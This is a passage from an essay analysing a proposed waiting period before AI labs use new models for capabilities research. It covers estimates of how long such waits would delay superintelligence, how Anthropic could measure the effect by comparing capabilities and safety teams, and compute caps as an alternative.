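The AI Futures Project's model makes a similar calculation for a series of future AI models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Both analyses also covered longer waits because Amodei wants the law to require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

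| Wait, applied to every new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (60-day wait) |

These are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes, and because both analyses use the same model, their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The total delay is longer than a single wait because each new generation of models has to wait again. But each wait delays progress by less than its full length because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with a model that is only slightly behind. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that there is no progress during the waits,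 and gets a delay of 84 days over six more generations of models. He considers even that far too little, and objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. If he is right about the company's reasons, competition limits how far it will slow down.

To learn how much the newest model helps, Anthropic could compare the teams that have to wait with those that don't. The rule covers only research that aims to improve capabilities, so safety researchers can presumably start using a new model at once. A basic estimate would be

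effect = change in capabilities teams' pace after day 14 − change in safety teams' pace over the same days

Subtracting the safety teams' change would remove the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a holiday or an outage. But the two groups do different work, and Anthropic is reportedly moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would also affect the comparison.

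The choice of measure would matter a lot. Lines of code change quickly but are a poor guide to progress, and too few research projects finish within two weeks to be worth counting. The time needed to find and repair a failed training job might be a good compromise, because such failures are frequent and can delay a model. Anthropic would probably have to repeat the comparison over several models before the results meant much.

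Researchers who know when the wait will end could also put off their hardest tasks until day 15. Output would then be unusually low before that date and unusually high after it, making the new model seem more useful than it is. Anthropic could reduce this problem by giving teams waits of different, randomly chosen lengths.

A small effect would show only that the newest model adds little to the one before it, because researchers would have used the older agents throughout. To measure the full value of coding agents, a lab would have to take every agent away from some teams for a while, but METR has found that many developers refuse to work without them.

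Testing the compute explanation would need a different restriction. Lifland's group favours caps on the total compute that labs use for AI research. Under such a cap, a lab couldn't move its chips from a restricted model to other research, as OpenAI did in August. If the lab's experiments slowed at once and its releases became less frequent some months later, that would be much stronger evidence for the compute explanation than any of the interruptions in 2026.
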